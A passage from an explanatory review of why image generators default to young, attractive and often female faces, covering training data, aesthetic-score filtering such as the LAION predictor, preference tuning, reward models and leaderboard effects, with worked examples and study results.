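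More recently, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Krea 2 on small hand-picked sets, one for each visual domain, and then merged the resulting models into one. Like Meta's team, they found that once there are enough pictures, quality matters far more than quantity. They were more cautious in pretraining, where they used aesthetic scores only to discard extremely poor images, reasoning that such scores can mistake deliberate blur for a fault. They deliberately pushed the model towards beauty later, when staff could at least see which pictures were influencing it.

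### AI-made pictures in the training data

Images from older generators are now all over the web, and a new model trained on them could pick up their defaults. Lee and colleagues excluded AI-made images from Krea 2's pretraining and built classifiers to find and remove them. They report that even a small proportion biases the output, because synthetic images "tend to be easier to learn". A network trained on both kinds will presumably learn the smooth, regular ones first. Lee and colleagues also think that copying such images limits quality.

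This is a developer's account of its own experience, and the bias it describes could lie more in texture or colour than in who appears. But if most generated people are young, light-skinned and attractive, every such picture that enters the next collection adds to a group that is already too large. Krea's ban covers only pretraining; its preference tuning began with a large set of synthetic picture pairs, most of which included at least one image from the model itself.

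### Do models draw average faces?

Huxiu's *AI，为什么总在画美女？* ("Why is AI always drawing beautiful women?", 2026), an article on a Chinese business site, offers an explanation that doesn't require biased selection. A generator learns the distribution of faces and produces ones near its centre, which would look beautiful because people find average faces attractive.

It is well established that people find averaged faces attractive. In 1990, Judith Langlois and Lori Roggman mathematically blended photographs of faces. People rated the blends more attractive than almost all the original faces, and blending more faces raised the ratings further. Critics objected that blending also removes blemishes. In 1994, David Perrett and colleagues found that people preferred a blend of only the most attractive faces to a blend of all the faces, and that exaggerating the difference between the two by 50% raised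 the ratings further. Japanese and white participants both preferred faces changed in this direction.

The claim about generators is the weak step, because drawing from a distribution is different from taking its average. Suppose 100 independent measurements describe a face, each with a standard deviation of 1. A typical face then lies about 10 units (the square root of 100) from the average face, and almost no face lies within 5. A model that copied its training data perfectly would produce faces as varied and, on average, as beautiful as those in the data. Something else has to pull the faces towards the average, such as fine-tuning on a narrow set of images or sampling settings that reduce variety.

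Huxiu cites a 2023 Australian National University study in which people judged AI-made white faces to be real more often than photographs of real white people. The researchers attributed this to the generated faces being closer to the average and so looking more typical. This is some evidence for the first half of the hypothesis, but the participants were judging realism, not beauty.

The ratings that Alvero and colleagues collected fit the second half poorly. If learning from many faces were enough to make the results beautiful, the faces from leading generators should beat ordinary photographs by similar amounts, yet OpenAI's did so by far more than Google's. Averageness also doesn't explain why some models show almost only women, since averaging men's and women's faces gives an androgynous one. A proper test would measure how far each generated face is from the average of the training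 faces, and check whether the closer ones get higher ratings when their skin is equally smooth. For now, averageness plausibly contributes to the beauty of generated faces, but it explains most of the differences between models poorly.

### Copying or amplifying

Data can explain a default only to the extent that models reproduce it. Seshadri and colleagues tested this for the share of women in 62 occupations, using Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the LAION pictures it learned from. For each occupation they calculated:

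amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures, and T is the percentage in the training pictures. A positive result means the generated pictures are further from an even split than the training pictures. The analysis excludes occupations where most of the people were women in one set of pictures and men in the other.

The model appeared to exaggerate the gender imbalance in its training data by 12.57 percentage points on average when the researchers compared short prompts with every caption that mentioned the job, including those that said "female mechanic". Using only captions that didn't mention sex lowered the figure to 8.66, and also choosing captions worded like the prompts lowered it to 4.35. When the researchers used the training captions themselves as prompts, the figure fell to 0.68.

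Women appeared in 25% of all the training pictures of engineers but 10% of the generated ones. They also appeared in 10% of the training pictures whose captions didn't mention sex, so the model had copied the part of the data that most resembled the prompt. Omissions in captions therefore matter, because a user who types only a job title gets pictures that reflect the most skewed part of the collection. Even compared with that part, the model still exaggerated the imbalance somewhat for two of the four prompt wordings, with no clear cause.

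Girrbach and colleagues looked more broadly, at thousands of words for social roles and traits. Where possible, they generated 100 usable pictures per word with each of two early versions of Stable Diffusion. A straight line fitted to the data accounted for 63% to 64% of the variation between words in the share of women. The same analysis for race was inconclusive because too few captions paired these words with people who weren't white.

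A good fit of this kind shows that words with more women in the data tend to yield more women in the pictures, but not that the overall share of women is the same in both. A later stage of training could add women to every category without changing the order of the categories, which would leave much of the fit intact. Both studies also examined models from 2022, before heavy preference tuning became common, so their finding that models mostly copy may not apply to current products.

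### Why LAION leans male and DALL·E 3 leaned female

LAION's faces are mostly male, but the people in DALL·E 3's pictures were disproportionately female. This difference doesn't show that aesthetic selection or preference tuning shifted the balance, because OpenAI trained DALL·E 3 on its own mixture of publicly available and licensed images. If that mixture contained mostly women, a model that reproduced it faithfully would also show mostly women in its pictures. Some of the evidence of the skew toward women also came from pictures that early testers had requested, and some testers may have asked for women.

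The looser safety filter would have raised the share of women, but only by keeping women whom a stricter filter would have removed, so it couldn't by itself create a female majority in a collection that never had one. The link between sex and age in LAION explains more. If something first pushes a model towards people in their twenties, it would show about 60% women even if it otherwise reproduced LAION faithfully. That would explain a modest female lean, but not the almost entirely female default of Google's model.

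The mismatch shows that counting the men and women in one famous dataset is a poor guide to which sex another company's product will depict by default. To find the stage responsible, researchers need to compare two models that differ only in that stage, like OpenAI's two copies of GLIDE.

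## How aesthetic filters select the training images

OpenAI could measure the effect of its safety filter because it had trained one copy of GLIDE without it. The evidence on aesthetic filters is less direct. Most of it comes from tests in which researchers feed pictures to an aesthetic predictor and check which would pass. The predictor they know best is LAION's.

### From picture to score

LAION's founder, the high school teacher Christoph Schuhmann, wanted a program that could predict how much people would say they liked an image on a scale from 1 to 10. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-AESTHETICS*, describes the result, now usually called the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor. It has two parts. CLIP, which LAION also used to match images with text, first turns the picture into a vector, here a list of 768 numbers that summarises what the picture shows. A much smaller network then turns the vector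 into a score. Because all its layers are linear, they amount to a single weighted sum:

score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₇₆₈v₇₆₈ + b

Each v is one of CLIP's numbers, each w is a weight learned from people's ratings, and b is a constant. A developer then chooses a threshold and keeps only the images whose scores reach it.

Suppose a phone snapshot of a nurse in a cluttered staff room scores 4.4, and a studio portrait of a model in scrubs scores 5.9. With a threshold of 5, only the portrait reaches the training set. These scores are invented, but *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) describes a similar pattern in 39 million scored images. Images with little colour or too much text scored low, and paintings and professional-looking photographs scored high.

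CLIP's numbers reflect the light, the subject and the person's looks together, and the formula has no separate terms for them. If people gave higher ratings to well-lit pictures that also tended to show young women, the weights could raise scores for both good lighting and young women.

Schuhmann scored the 2.37 billion LAION images that had English captions. About half, or 1.2 billion, scored at least 4.5, and 600 million scored at least 5. Only 12 million scored at least 6, and 625,000 at least 6.5. The first version of Stable Diffusion was trained on the images that scored at least 5. Researchers often use the 625,000 top-scoring images for fine-tuning and for testing new training methods.

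### Whose ratings trained the predictor

*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) uses code, documentation and an unlisted YouTube video to reconstruct how Schuhmann made the predictor. It counts 428,632 training images from three sources.

| Training images | Number | Average ratings per image | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs from DPChallenge, an online photography contest | 255,530 | 210.1 | Members of the site |
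| AI-made pictures from a bot on the chat service Discord | 146,372 | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| Logos found in LAION-5B | 26,730 | 1.48 | 18 volunteers |

The contest photographs and their votes date from 2002 to 2012, when most internet users lived in Western countries, and the site was in English. Its members judged how good a photograph was for the theme of a particular contest, such as skies, which isn't the question the predictor is supposed to answer. The researchers who first collected these votes found that photographs for themes such as fear got lower scores, and that unconventional photographs tended to divide the voters. The predictor learned only from each picture's average score, so it treats a picture that half the voters loved and half disliked the same as one that everybody found ordinary.

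The other two sources reflect the taste of far fewer people. Fifty users supplied 87.4% of the ratings of the bot's pictures, and the typical picture had only one rating. Each picture counts once in training, however many people rated it, so one bot user's vote had roughly as much influence as 175 contest votes. According to the documentation for these ratings, the raters were mostly AI developers and enthusiasts, probably from the United States and Europe, with a taste for fantasy and "nerdy" subjects.

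Schuhmann made some of the remaining choices according to his own taste. More complex networks predicted people's ratings slightly more accurately, but he chose the linear one because its ranking of LAION's images looked best to him. Taylor and colleagues found that he used the same approach to decide how to combine the three sources. He asked others to improve the predictor with better data. As of January 2026, LAION had not released a successor.

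One test suggests that asking people how much they liked an image was reasonable. In *Aesthetics in Visual Training Datasets*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Offerman (2023) had people rate pictures of buildings and found that this question worked as well as several methods with more scientific backing. The predictor's scores only partly matched people's ratings, and the mismatches were clearest among pictures that people rated very high or very low. This matters for strict filters, which keep only the highest-scoring images. The samples were small, and the test covered only buildings, so it provides no evidence about faces.

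### Which images score highest

To find out what the predictor rewards, Taylor and colleagues compared the captions of the 625,000 images that score at least 6.5 with those of the 1.2 billion that score at least 4.5. They used *pointwise mutual information* (PMI), which measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance:

PMI = log [ P(word and high score) / (P(word) × P(high score)) ]

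P(word and high score) is the share of all images that have both a high score and the word in their caption. If "woman" appeared in 1% of all captions but 2% of the captions of high-scoring images, the fraction would be 2 and the PMI would be positive. A PMI of 0 means the word is equally common in both sets of captions, and a negative PMI means it is rarer in the captions of high-scoring images.

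Of all the identity terms tested, "woman" and "women" were the most overrepresented in the captions of high-scoring images, as measured by PMI. Mentions of men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews and Muslims were less common in these captions than chance would predict, while mentions of Hindus, Buddhists and Christians were more common. In the top subset, 15,706 captions mention a woman or women, 102 use the word "gay", 20 "lesbian", 9 "transgender" and none "non-binary". A model fine-tuned on this subset would train on almost no images captioned with any of the last four terms.

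These figures count words, which are only a rough guide to the people pictured. "White" and "Latino" both had a PMI of −0.95, so they appeared about 39% as often as expected if the logarithm is natural, or 52% if it is to base 2. But a search for "white" also finds white dresses and white horses, and captions seldom mention that a person is white. The result for women is more reliable, though it doesn't establish that a picture scores higher because it shows a woman. The top subset also draws on different websites from the larger collection, where the leading sources are mostly online shops, stock-photo agencies and web hosts. The top subset has many more images from sites where artists and photographers show their work, such as DeviantArt, Flickr and 500px. If those sites simply have more portraits of women, a predictor that rewarded skilled photography would favour images of women even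 if it gave no weight to the subject's sex.

Strict filtering also reduces the share of pictures that show people. Taylor and colleagues looked at a random sample of photographs and artworks. People were the subject of 20 of the 30 images that scored between 5.5 and 6.5, but only 7 of the 27 that scored at least 6.5. The rest of the higher-scoring group were landscapes, nature scenes and cityscapes. A model may therefore learn more about scenery than about people from the highest-scoring images.

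The team also scored two art collections. Of 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, only 177 reached 6.5. Most were Western paintings or Japanese prints, and two Japanese printmakers, Hokusai and Hiroshige, made 55 of the 177. None came from the Islamic or Egyptian departments, or from the department that covers Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas. Taylor and colleagues attribute this pattern to an "imperial gaze", a habit of judging all art by white, Western taste.

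The museum's scores partly support a simpler explanation, that photographs of objects such as vases and masks score poorly wherever the objects come from. Greek and Roman art, which is familiar to Western taste, had the lowest median of any department, at 4.29. European sculpture and decorative arts had a median of 4.72, almost the same as the 4.71 for Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas. Taylor and colleagues accept that the preference for flat, figurative pictures may explain part of the gap.

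The second collection, 81,444 mostly Western works from the WikiArt website, gives a fairer comparison of styles. Cityscapes, landscapes and portraits make up 39% of these works but 73% of those that score at least 6.5. The predictor rated 208 of 214 pictures by Édouard Cortès, a painter of Paris streets, 6.5 or higher, but only 1 of 762 by Picasso. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings scored 6 or higher. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor is better described as a measure of photorealism than of beauty.

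They also connect the result for women with the "male gaze", the idea that art shows women for men's pleasure. The WikiArt scores fit that idea less well. About 5% of portraits scored 6.5 or higher, compared with 3 of 1,923 nude paintings, so nudity in art does not explain the higher scores of images captioned "woman".

### Why a strict threshold matters more than a loose one

How much a filter changes the mix of people depends heavily on where the developer sets the threshold. In a hypothetical pool, half the images show group A and half show group B. Each group's scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread, but A's average is 0.2 standard deviations higher. The table gives A's share of the images that pass the filter at different thresholds.

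| Images kept | Group A's share |
|---|---|
| All but the bottom 10% | 51% |
| Top 70% | 52% |
| Top half | 54% |
| Top quarter | 56% |
| Top 0.5% | 64% |
| Top 0.05% | 67% |

The scores themselves are identical in every row. The difference arises because a small shift in a bell curve hardly affects its middle but has a large proportional effect on its tail. With the pool's average at zero, the ratio of A's images to B's at a score t standard deviations above it is:

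ratio at t = e^(0.2 × t)

The ratio is 1 at the average. It rises to 1.9 at t = 3.3, roughly where the top 0.05% begins, and keeps growing beyond that.

The cuts in the table roughly match those that people have used. LAION's thresholds of 4.5, 5 and 6 keep about the top half, the top quarter and the top 0.5% of its English-captioned images, and the 625,000 images that score at least 6.5 are 0.05% of the 1.2 billion that score at least 4.5. The gap of 0.2 standard deviations is invented, but small. Above 5, the sizes of LAION's subsets fit a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.55 points, so the gap is about a tenth of a point on the ten-point scale, a difference few people would notice between two pictures.

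The arithmetic also limits how much the audit can explain. Taylor and colleagues measured the effect on words at a cutoff of 6.5, where any bias is most visible, while Stable Diffusion's training set used a cutoff of 5. A filter that changes an even split to 56% would be at most a minor cause of a default. The pictures from Google's model were 94% women, and even the strictest cutoff in the table would need a gap of about 0.75 standard deviations to produce that share from an even pool.

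For Krea 2, Lee and colleagues used a filter that dropped only extremely poor images, much like the one in the top row of the table. They introduced it only when they raised the resolution of the training images, and they didn't show the model high-scoring images more often than others. Their stated reason was to preserve a variety of styles, but a light filter also preserves variety in the people shown. If pictures of older nurses score slightly lower on average, removing only the worst images still keeps nearly all of those pictures in the collection.

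They also argue that a bad picture with an accurate caption can be useful. A model that has learned what "blurry" looks like can make a blurry picture on request, or avoid one. But a loose filter at the start doesn't guarantee varied faces at the end, because a reward model for general aesthetic quality is the main influence in the last stage of Krea 2's training.

### What happens when only the skin tone changes

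When two different photographs get different scores, it is hard to tell whether the person, the light, the camera or the pose caused the difference. To avoid this problem, Xu altered only skin tone within each picture in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (August 2026). Xu made six new versions of each of 210 photographs of real faces, with the skin up to 15 points lighter or darker on a 100-point scale, and did the same with 54 images from Stable Diffusion XL. Xu then scored every version with the LAION predictor and three reward models, PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2.

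On the synthetic images, the LAION predictor gave higher scores to darker skin. Xu also simulated the common practice of generating several candidates and keeping the one with the highest score. With four candidates at a time, the selected images had darker skin than randomly chosen ones by 26 degrees on a scale that dermatologists use, or about one Fitzpatrick type. Someone who tested only synthetic images would have concluded that the predictor strongly favours dark skin.

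On real photographs, by contrast, the original usually scored near the top, and both lighter and darker versions scored lower. Xu's measure of directional preference, which is negative when darker versions score higher, was −0.211 on synthetic images and +0.032 on real ones. The preference for lighter skin on real photographs is statistically detectable but less than a sixth the size of the preference for darker skin on synthetic images. When Xu picked the best of four candidates, the skin tone changed by only 0.2 degrees, too little to distinguish from zero.

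To test whether the drop in score was a reaction to skin in particular, Xu changed the lightness of everything except the skin by the same amounts. The LAION predictor's scores fell about 0.8 times as much as when the skin was changed, and the uncertainty range includes an equal drop. Blurring the whole picture lowered the scores about six times as much as changing the skin did. Xu calls this a *fidelity preference*, meaning that the predictor mostly gives lower scores to altered photographs, whatever the alteration.

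That description doesn't fit all four programs. PickScore also gave lower scores to pictures with altered skin, but it gave higher scores to strongly blurred ones. ImageReward gave higher scores when Xu shifted all the colours. HPSv2 hardly reacted to any of the changes, but selection can enlarge even tiny preferences. Picking the picture it scored highest out of four moved the skin tone of real faces 4.3 degrees towards lighter.

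Xu attributes the result for synthetic images to how Stable Diffusion XL renders different skin tones. This is plausible but incomplete, because the rest of each synthetic picture also stayed the same when the skin changed. Perhaps the model had made the faces too bright, so darkening them made them look more natural. Whatever the cause, a bias that a predictor shows on AI-made faces may not appear on the photographs it filters.

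The study doesn't affect Taylor and colleagues' findings about captions and art, because Xu didn't test captions, artworks or a person's sex. Xu also points out that lightening somebody's skin doesn't change their hair or the shape of their face, so the experiment can't rule out a bias between racial groups. A more basic limit is that Xu compared each photograph only with altered copies of itself, while a training filter compares photographs of different people. If pictures of one group are more often dim or blurred, filtering with a predictor that scores clean photographs higher will remove more of that group's pictures, even if the predictor has no preference for any skin tone.

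Body type was harder to test because when Xu made the torsos in 54 synthetic pictures up to 20% narrower or wider, this also distorted the images. Scores fell as distortion increased (correlation −0.40) but were almost unrelated to the measured width of the body (0.004). Xu therefore makes no claim about whether the programs favour thin people. In a small pilot with photographs of 62 real athletes, the LAION predictor's scores varied with body shape, but the link was no longer statistically significant after accounting for height, sex and sport.

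The experiment did not include attractiveness or age, the traits on which the defaults of different image models agree most. The strongest conclusion the two audits share is that the LAION predictor gives higher scores to clean, realistic photographs. Filtering for such photographs could still favour young and good-looking people if skilled photographers most often choose them as subjects, but neither study measures the size of that effect.

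### How developers use aesthetic scores now

Aesthetic filters remain common in image models from late 2025 and 2026, often with a loose threshold early in training and a stricter one later. Microsoft's *Mage-Flow* (2026) gives unusually complete figures. The first stage of training used 1.2 billion images that scored at least 4.5. The threshold then rose to 5.5 for 600 million images, 6.0 for 300 million and 6.5 for the 150 million used in fine-tuning. Microsoft also tightened its limits on resolution and watermarks, so the aesthetic score accounts for only part of the reduction. The scores come from a newer predictor than LAION's, and the two scales aren't equivalent.

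Alibaba followed a similar order. According to *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), it applied no aesthetic filter to the small images used first, added one when it introduced images 1,024 pixels wide, and made its filters stricter for fine-tuning. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) describes an aesthetic-score threshold that rises from 3.0 to 4.6 during pretraining, after which a second program, ArtiMuse, is used to remove more images. Fine-tuning sets can have several such requirements. For *SeFi-Image* (2026), each of about 650,000 pictures had to reach minimum scores for aesthetics, composition and a clear subject.

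This order makes sense for a developer who wants broad knowledge first and a polished look afterwards. It also puts the most strictly selected images among the last used in training. Meta's experience with Emu showed that a small set of images at that stage can change the look of everything the model makes.

Some developers apply one cut to a whole collection. *MONET* (2026), an open dataset for training image models, excludes pictures from LAION and another large web collection that have aesthetic scores below 5.0. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) removed everything with an ArtiMuse score below 60. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) cut by rank instead. It used a language model that can read images to score each picture, removed those with faulty text or a poor match to their captions, and kept the top 70% of the rest by aesthetic score. A cut by rank makes its strictness clear because it states the share of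 pictures kept. In the invented pool, keeping the top 70% would raise group A's share from 50% to 52%.

Baidu went further than filtering for its ERNIE-Image model. According to *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026), Baidu sorted its pictures into 10,000 categories and trained the model more often on high-scoring pictures within each category. It also gave more weight to categories with better scores overall. Krea's team avoided this practice. How much it changes the training mix depends on how steeply the weight rises with the score. If the weight were proportional to a score like LAION's, group A would still make up only about 51% of the mix, but a steeper rule could have the effect of a strict threshold.

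*WeLM-Image* (2026) also treats the score as adjustable. It keeps a pool of 600 million scored images so that mixtures can be assembled with different balances of quality and coverage. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) aims to remove unappealing pictures while keeping a range of realistic, artistic and design work. But a range of styles doesn't guarantee a range of people, since a collection can include oil paintings, film stills and fashion photographs in which everyone is 25.

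LAION's predictor is still in use, for example as an optional filter for computer-rendered training pictures in *BlendFusion* (2026), but several companies have replaced it with their own. *Z-Image* (2025) describes one trained on labels from professional annotators. *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* reports that LAION's predictor gives AI-made images disproportionately high scores. This is unsurprising, since a third of the predictor's training pictures came from a bot. If the report is right, a filter based on the predictor would favour the images that many developers now try to exclude.

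Baidu had a different complaint about ArtiMuse, which gave high scores to candid photographs of everyday life, such as amateurs dancing in a public park. Baidu trained a predictor on people's choices between two pictures, asking them to judge only which one looked more aesthetically pleasing. That instruction is sensible for a company that wants beautiful pictures, but candid snapshots show ordinary people of the kind that image models rarely produce by default. A predictor that scores these snapshots lower will make them rarer in the training data. Replacing LAION's predictor can therefore fix its technical faults and still narrow the range of people in the training images.

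A few developers avoid most filtering. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes a training set made by removing duplicates and AI-made pictures from about 5 billion images, which left 3 billion. The developers applied no further filter of their own. Their captions mention flaws such as watermarks and blurry faces so that the model can learn to recognise them. In an early test, they trained one small model on about 1.2 billion images and another on the 43% of those images that passed rules for size, brightness, colour and watermarks. The second model did worse on three of four overall measures and about the same on the fourth. It scored 0.12 for rendering text, compared with 0.52 for the first.

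None of those rules used an aesthetic score, and the test measured image quality and how well the model followed prompts, but not who appeared. It does weaken one argument for heavy filtering, that a model needs clean training data to make good pictures. If accurate captions can provide much of the same benefit, a developer can keep the staff-room snapshots and still give users a polished portrait when they ask for one.

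## How preference tuning favours attractive faces

Preference tuning follows the initial training and relies on people's choices between finished pictures, often through a reward model that predicts those choices. If people tend to choose the picture with the better-looking person, tuning can make the generator produce better-looking people even when a prompt doesn't mention looks. The generator may therefore produce nothing like the staff-room snapshots, even if they are kept in the training data.

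### From a click to a score

Suppose two pictures fit the prompt "a photo of a nurse on a break". One nurse is strikingly good-looking and the other looks ordinary. A rater picks the first. The record shows only which picture won, so the developer can't tell whether the rater liked the light, the composition or the face.

The instructions given to raters seldom rule out choosing an image because of an attractive face. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) compares the instructions used for several public preference datasets. Pick-a-Pic told people to "Click the image you personally prefer." Raters for the HPS series of reward models ranked images by a mixture of personal taste, image quality and fit with the prompt. ImageReward's raters had the least scope to apply their own taste, since their instructions mentioned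 fit, fidelity and harmlessness.

Many reward models turn choices into scores with the *Bradley-Terry model*, an old statistical formula for ranking competitors by the results of their matches:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of two pictures made from the same prompt. Equal scores give each picture a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring picture's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the network until the formula assigns high probabilities to the choices people made. If people choose pictures of good-looking nurses over equally good pictures of ordinary-looking ones 60% of the time, the best-fitting lead is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points. Good looks then raise the score, just as sharp focus does.

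The results of preference tuning also depend on who rates the images. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes its raters in unusual detail. About 56% were women, and 89% were between 18 and 40, which the team counts as an advantage because such people know current fashion trends. To qualify, raters had to agree with a panel of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. The dataset also includes real photographs as examples of high quality, all from the top 10% of their category by aesthetic score. The reward model therefore learns what counts as a good photograph partly from pictures that had already passed an aesthetic filter.

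Young raters may skew scores. In *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026), a program repeatedly rewrote prompts to suit the predicted taste of different age groups, and the results differed significantly by age group. This suggests that a pool with few people over 40 doesn't represent everyone well, though it doesn't establish that older raters would choose older faces.

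Between 9 and 19 people judged each new pair for HPSv3, and the team trained only on pairs with a confidence score of at least 0.95. (A pair on which eight of nine raters agreed scored 0.98, so the score isn't a simple share of votes.) This filter removes careless answers, but Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) object in *Position* that it also removes genuine disagreement, which is where unusual tastes would appear.

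Discarding pairs on which raters disagree can also exaggerate a mild preference. Suppose nine raters each have an independent 60% chance of choosing the more attractive face, and a developer keeps only the unanimous pairs. The attractive face wins 97% of the remaining pairs, and the best-fitting lead grows from 0.4 points to 3.6. The real effect must be smaller, because people often agree for other reasons, such as a malformed hand in one of the pictures.

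### From a score to a new default

A developer who tuned only for reward would risk a generator that makes the same high-scoring picture every time. The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the original model. In the standard formulation, training maximises the average reward minus β times the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the tuned distribution has moved from the original one. The best possible solution is:

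p_tuned(picture) = p_original(picture) × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The smaller β is, the more a given difference in reward changes the output.

Now divide the pictures for a prompt into those with attractive faces and those with ordinary ones, and suppose every attractive face earns the same extra reward. The odds of an attractive face are then multiplied by exp(extra reward / β):

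| Attractive faces before tuning | After, with an extra reward of β | After, with an extra reward of 2β |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 45% |
| 50% | 73% | 88% |
| 90% | 96% | 99% |

A generator that made half its nurses attractive would therefore make 73% or 88% of them attractive, even with the same prompts. The formula also implies that a reward that scores men and women equally leaves their shares unchanged, so it doesn't correct an existing imbalance. A group that the original model never produces stays at zero, however high its reward would be.

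Real training only approximates this solution. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) builds on a common method called GRPO, in which the generator makes a group of pictures from one prompt. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each picture's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 3.00, 3.00, 3.02 and 3.02 become −1, −1, +1 and +1, just as rewards of 2, 2, 4 and 4 would. So if the pictures in a group are equally good apart from the faces, a tiny preference for good looks can count as much as a large one. The Qwen and Krea teams both reduce this risk by favouring prompts whose pictures receive clearly different scores.

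Other methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), skip the reward model. DPO trains the generator directly on the pairs, making the chosen picture more likely relative to the rejected one. While tuning Krea 2, Lee and colleagues found that the model often did this by making both pictures less likely, the rejected one more quickly. This pushes the model away from its original distribution in directions that no rater chose, so they designed a variant of DPO to limit the drift.

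### Do people really choose the better-looking face?

Mannering and colleagues asked 47 people to rank the faces in each of 20 sets of four. The participants believed that all the faces were AI-made, but half were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. Some participants were told to rank by "image fidelity/quality" and others by their aesthetic preference. Afterwards, everyone rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

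The main analysis used only the two real photographs in each set, so the rankings could not reflect how well an image imitated a photograph. People tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, even when they were judging fidelity (p = 0.0018). The tendency was stronger under the aesthetic instruction (p = 0.0006), and the difference between the two instructions was significant (p = 0.028). More trustworthy-looking faces also ranked higher, though the evidence was weaker, and familiarity made no clear difference.

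The study's greatest weakness is that people rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so somebody who had just put a picture first may have rated the face in it more generously. The photographs may also have differed in lighting or sharpness, although the collection labelled none of them as blurred. The study makes it likely that looks affect judgements of quality, but its p-values, which measure how hard the results are to explain by chance, don't measure how strong the preference is.

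### What this does to leaderboards

Public leaderboards use the same kind of choice. On LMArena, a user types a prompt, sees pictures from two models and picks one. Each model has an Elo rating, a system borrowed from chess, which rises when it wins and falls when it loses. Elo is the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead/400))

Mannering and colleagues used their participants' rankings to simulate 10,000 contests between two teams of faces. One team was the less attractive real photographs, which averaged 34 for attractiveness. The other was the more attractive AI-made faces, which averaged 68. The AI team finished about 124 points ahead, which corresponds to winning 67% of the time. Its lead was 117 points among people judging fidelity and 131 among those judging aesthetics.

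When the researchers instead matched the more attractive real photographs (64) with less attractive AI-made faces (54), the real ones led by only 12 points overall. Among people judging fidelity, the AI-made faces still led by 3 points. The gap in looks was much smaller in this second contest, so the result should be closer. But a straight line through the two results would put the AI-made faces about 19 points ahead at equal attractiveness, so looks may not fully explain the results. Mannering and colleagues chose the sets of faces using ratings that participants gave after ranking, and they present the simulation as a possible weakness of leaderboards, not a measurement of any real one.

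A lead of 124 points is large for the field. Xu and colleagues report that preference tuning raised Qwen-Image-2.0's arena rating by 78 points. But a real leaderboard includes many prompts without people. If faces decided a fifth of the contests and the models were otherwise equal, a model that won 67% of those contests would lead by about 24 points.

Even a small lead gives developers a reason not to correct the bias. A company that made its default faces plainer could fall on the leaderboard even if its pictures were otherwise just as good. In August 2026, LMArena's leaderboard for open-weight image models, which anyone can download, listed 18 models. Mannering and colleagues found that 10 of them had gone through preference tuning and 3 had not. The documentation for the other 5 was unclear.

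### Which facial features raise a reward score

The same researchers then tested the reward models directly. They took 100 faces from CelebA-HQ and used an editing program to strengthen or weaken 40 labelled features, such as "young", "chubby" or "attractive", one at a time. They used the reward models to score the resulting 16,000 pictures against the caption "a photo of a face" and measured how closely the score followed the strength of each edit.

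| Reward model | Correlation between score and "attractive" | Rank of "attractive" among the 40 features | Another strong correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 1st | chubby, −0.58 |
| PickScore | 0.64 | 1st | young, +0.56 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 1st | chubby, −0.45 |
| MPS | 0.49 | 1st | chubby, −0.46 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 4th | narrow eyes, −0.39 |

The last column is relevant to default age and build. Making a face look heavier lowered its score in three of the models, and making it look younger raised its score in at least two (the correlation for HPSv3 was 0.37).

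CLIP, from which several reward models were developed, and the LAION aesthetic predictor did not have this kind of training, and "attractive" was not among the five strongest features for either. This suggests that the link with attractiveness comes from preference data. The LAION predictor's scores rose most with blond hair, a pointy nose, earrings and arched eyebrows, and fell with a moustache. Most of these features are more typical of women than of attractive people in general, which fits the fact that the word "woman" was overrepresented in the captions of its highest-scoring images.

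The editing program may have changed more than one feature at once. If the people who labelled CelebA-HQ mostly called young women attractive, then making a face more "attractive" will also make it younger and more feminine. Using real photographs avoids faulty edits, but the features still overlap. HPSv3 is the only one of the five reward models trained partly on real photographs. Its scores correlated with attractiveness at 0.35 in each of two collections, so attractiveness accounted for about 12% of the variation in its scores. In a regression that dropped the less useful features one by one, "attractive" remained far longer than any other feature.

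When a language model wrote a more detailed caption for each edited face, the correlation with attractiveness usually fell, and for ImageReward it disappeared. Perhaps a specific prompt gives the reward model more details to compare with the image. If so, the bias would be strongest for short prompts that don't describe the person's looks.

### What happens to the faces

Tuning an image generator with a biased score can carry the bias into its pictures. Mannering and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2.1 and a small face generator with PickScore. They measured attractiveness from 0 to 1 with a program trained on people's judgements of real photographs. The program agreed with those judgements 81% of the time. Average attractiveness rose in both generators as training went on. They also compared 1,000 faces from the face generator before and after tuning, using the same starting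 noise. The later faces tended to be younger and more female, and many that the software had classified as non-white became white.

They also tried ReNO, which doesn't retrain the generator but repeatedly adjusts the random noise a picture starts from to raise its reward score. For the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", 20 steps of adjustment using HPSv2.1 as the reward model raised the average predicted attractiveness from 0.15 to 0.87 on the generator PixArt-α and from 0.49 to 0.69 on SDXL-Turbo. The reward model received the prompt as input, yet its score rose as the pictures matched the prompt less.

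In a smaller follow-up with 300 pictures, 61 faces changed from male to female and only 3 changed the other way. Nearly all the faces that changed age group became younger.

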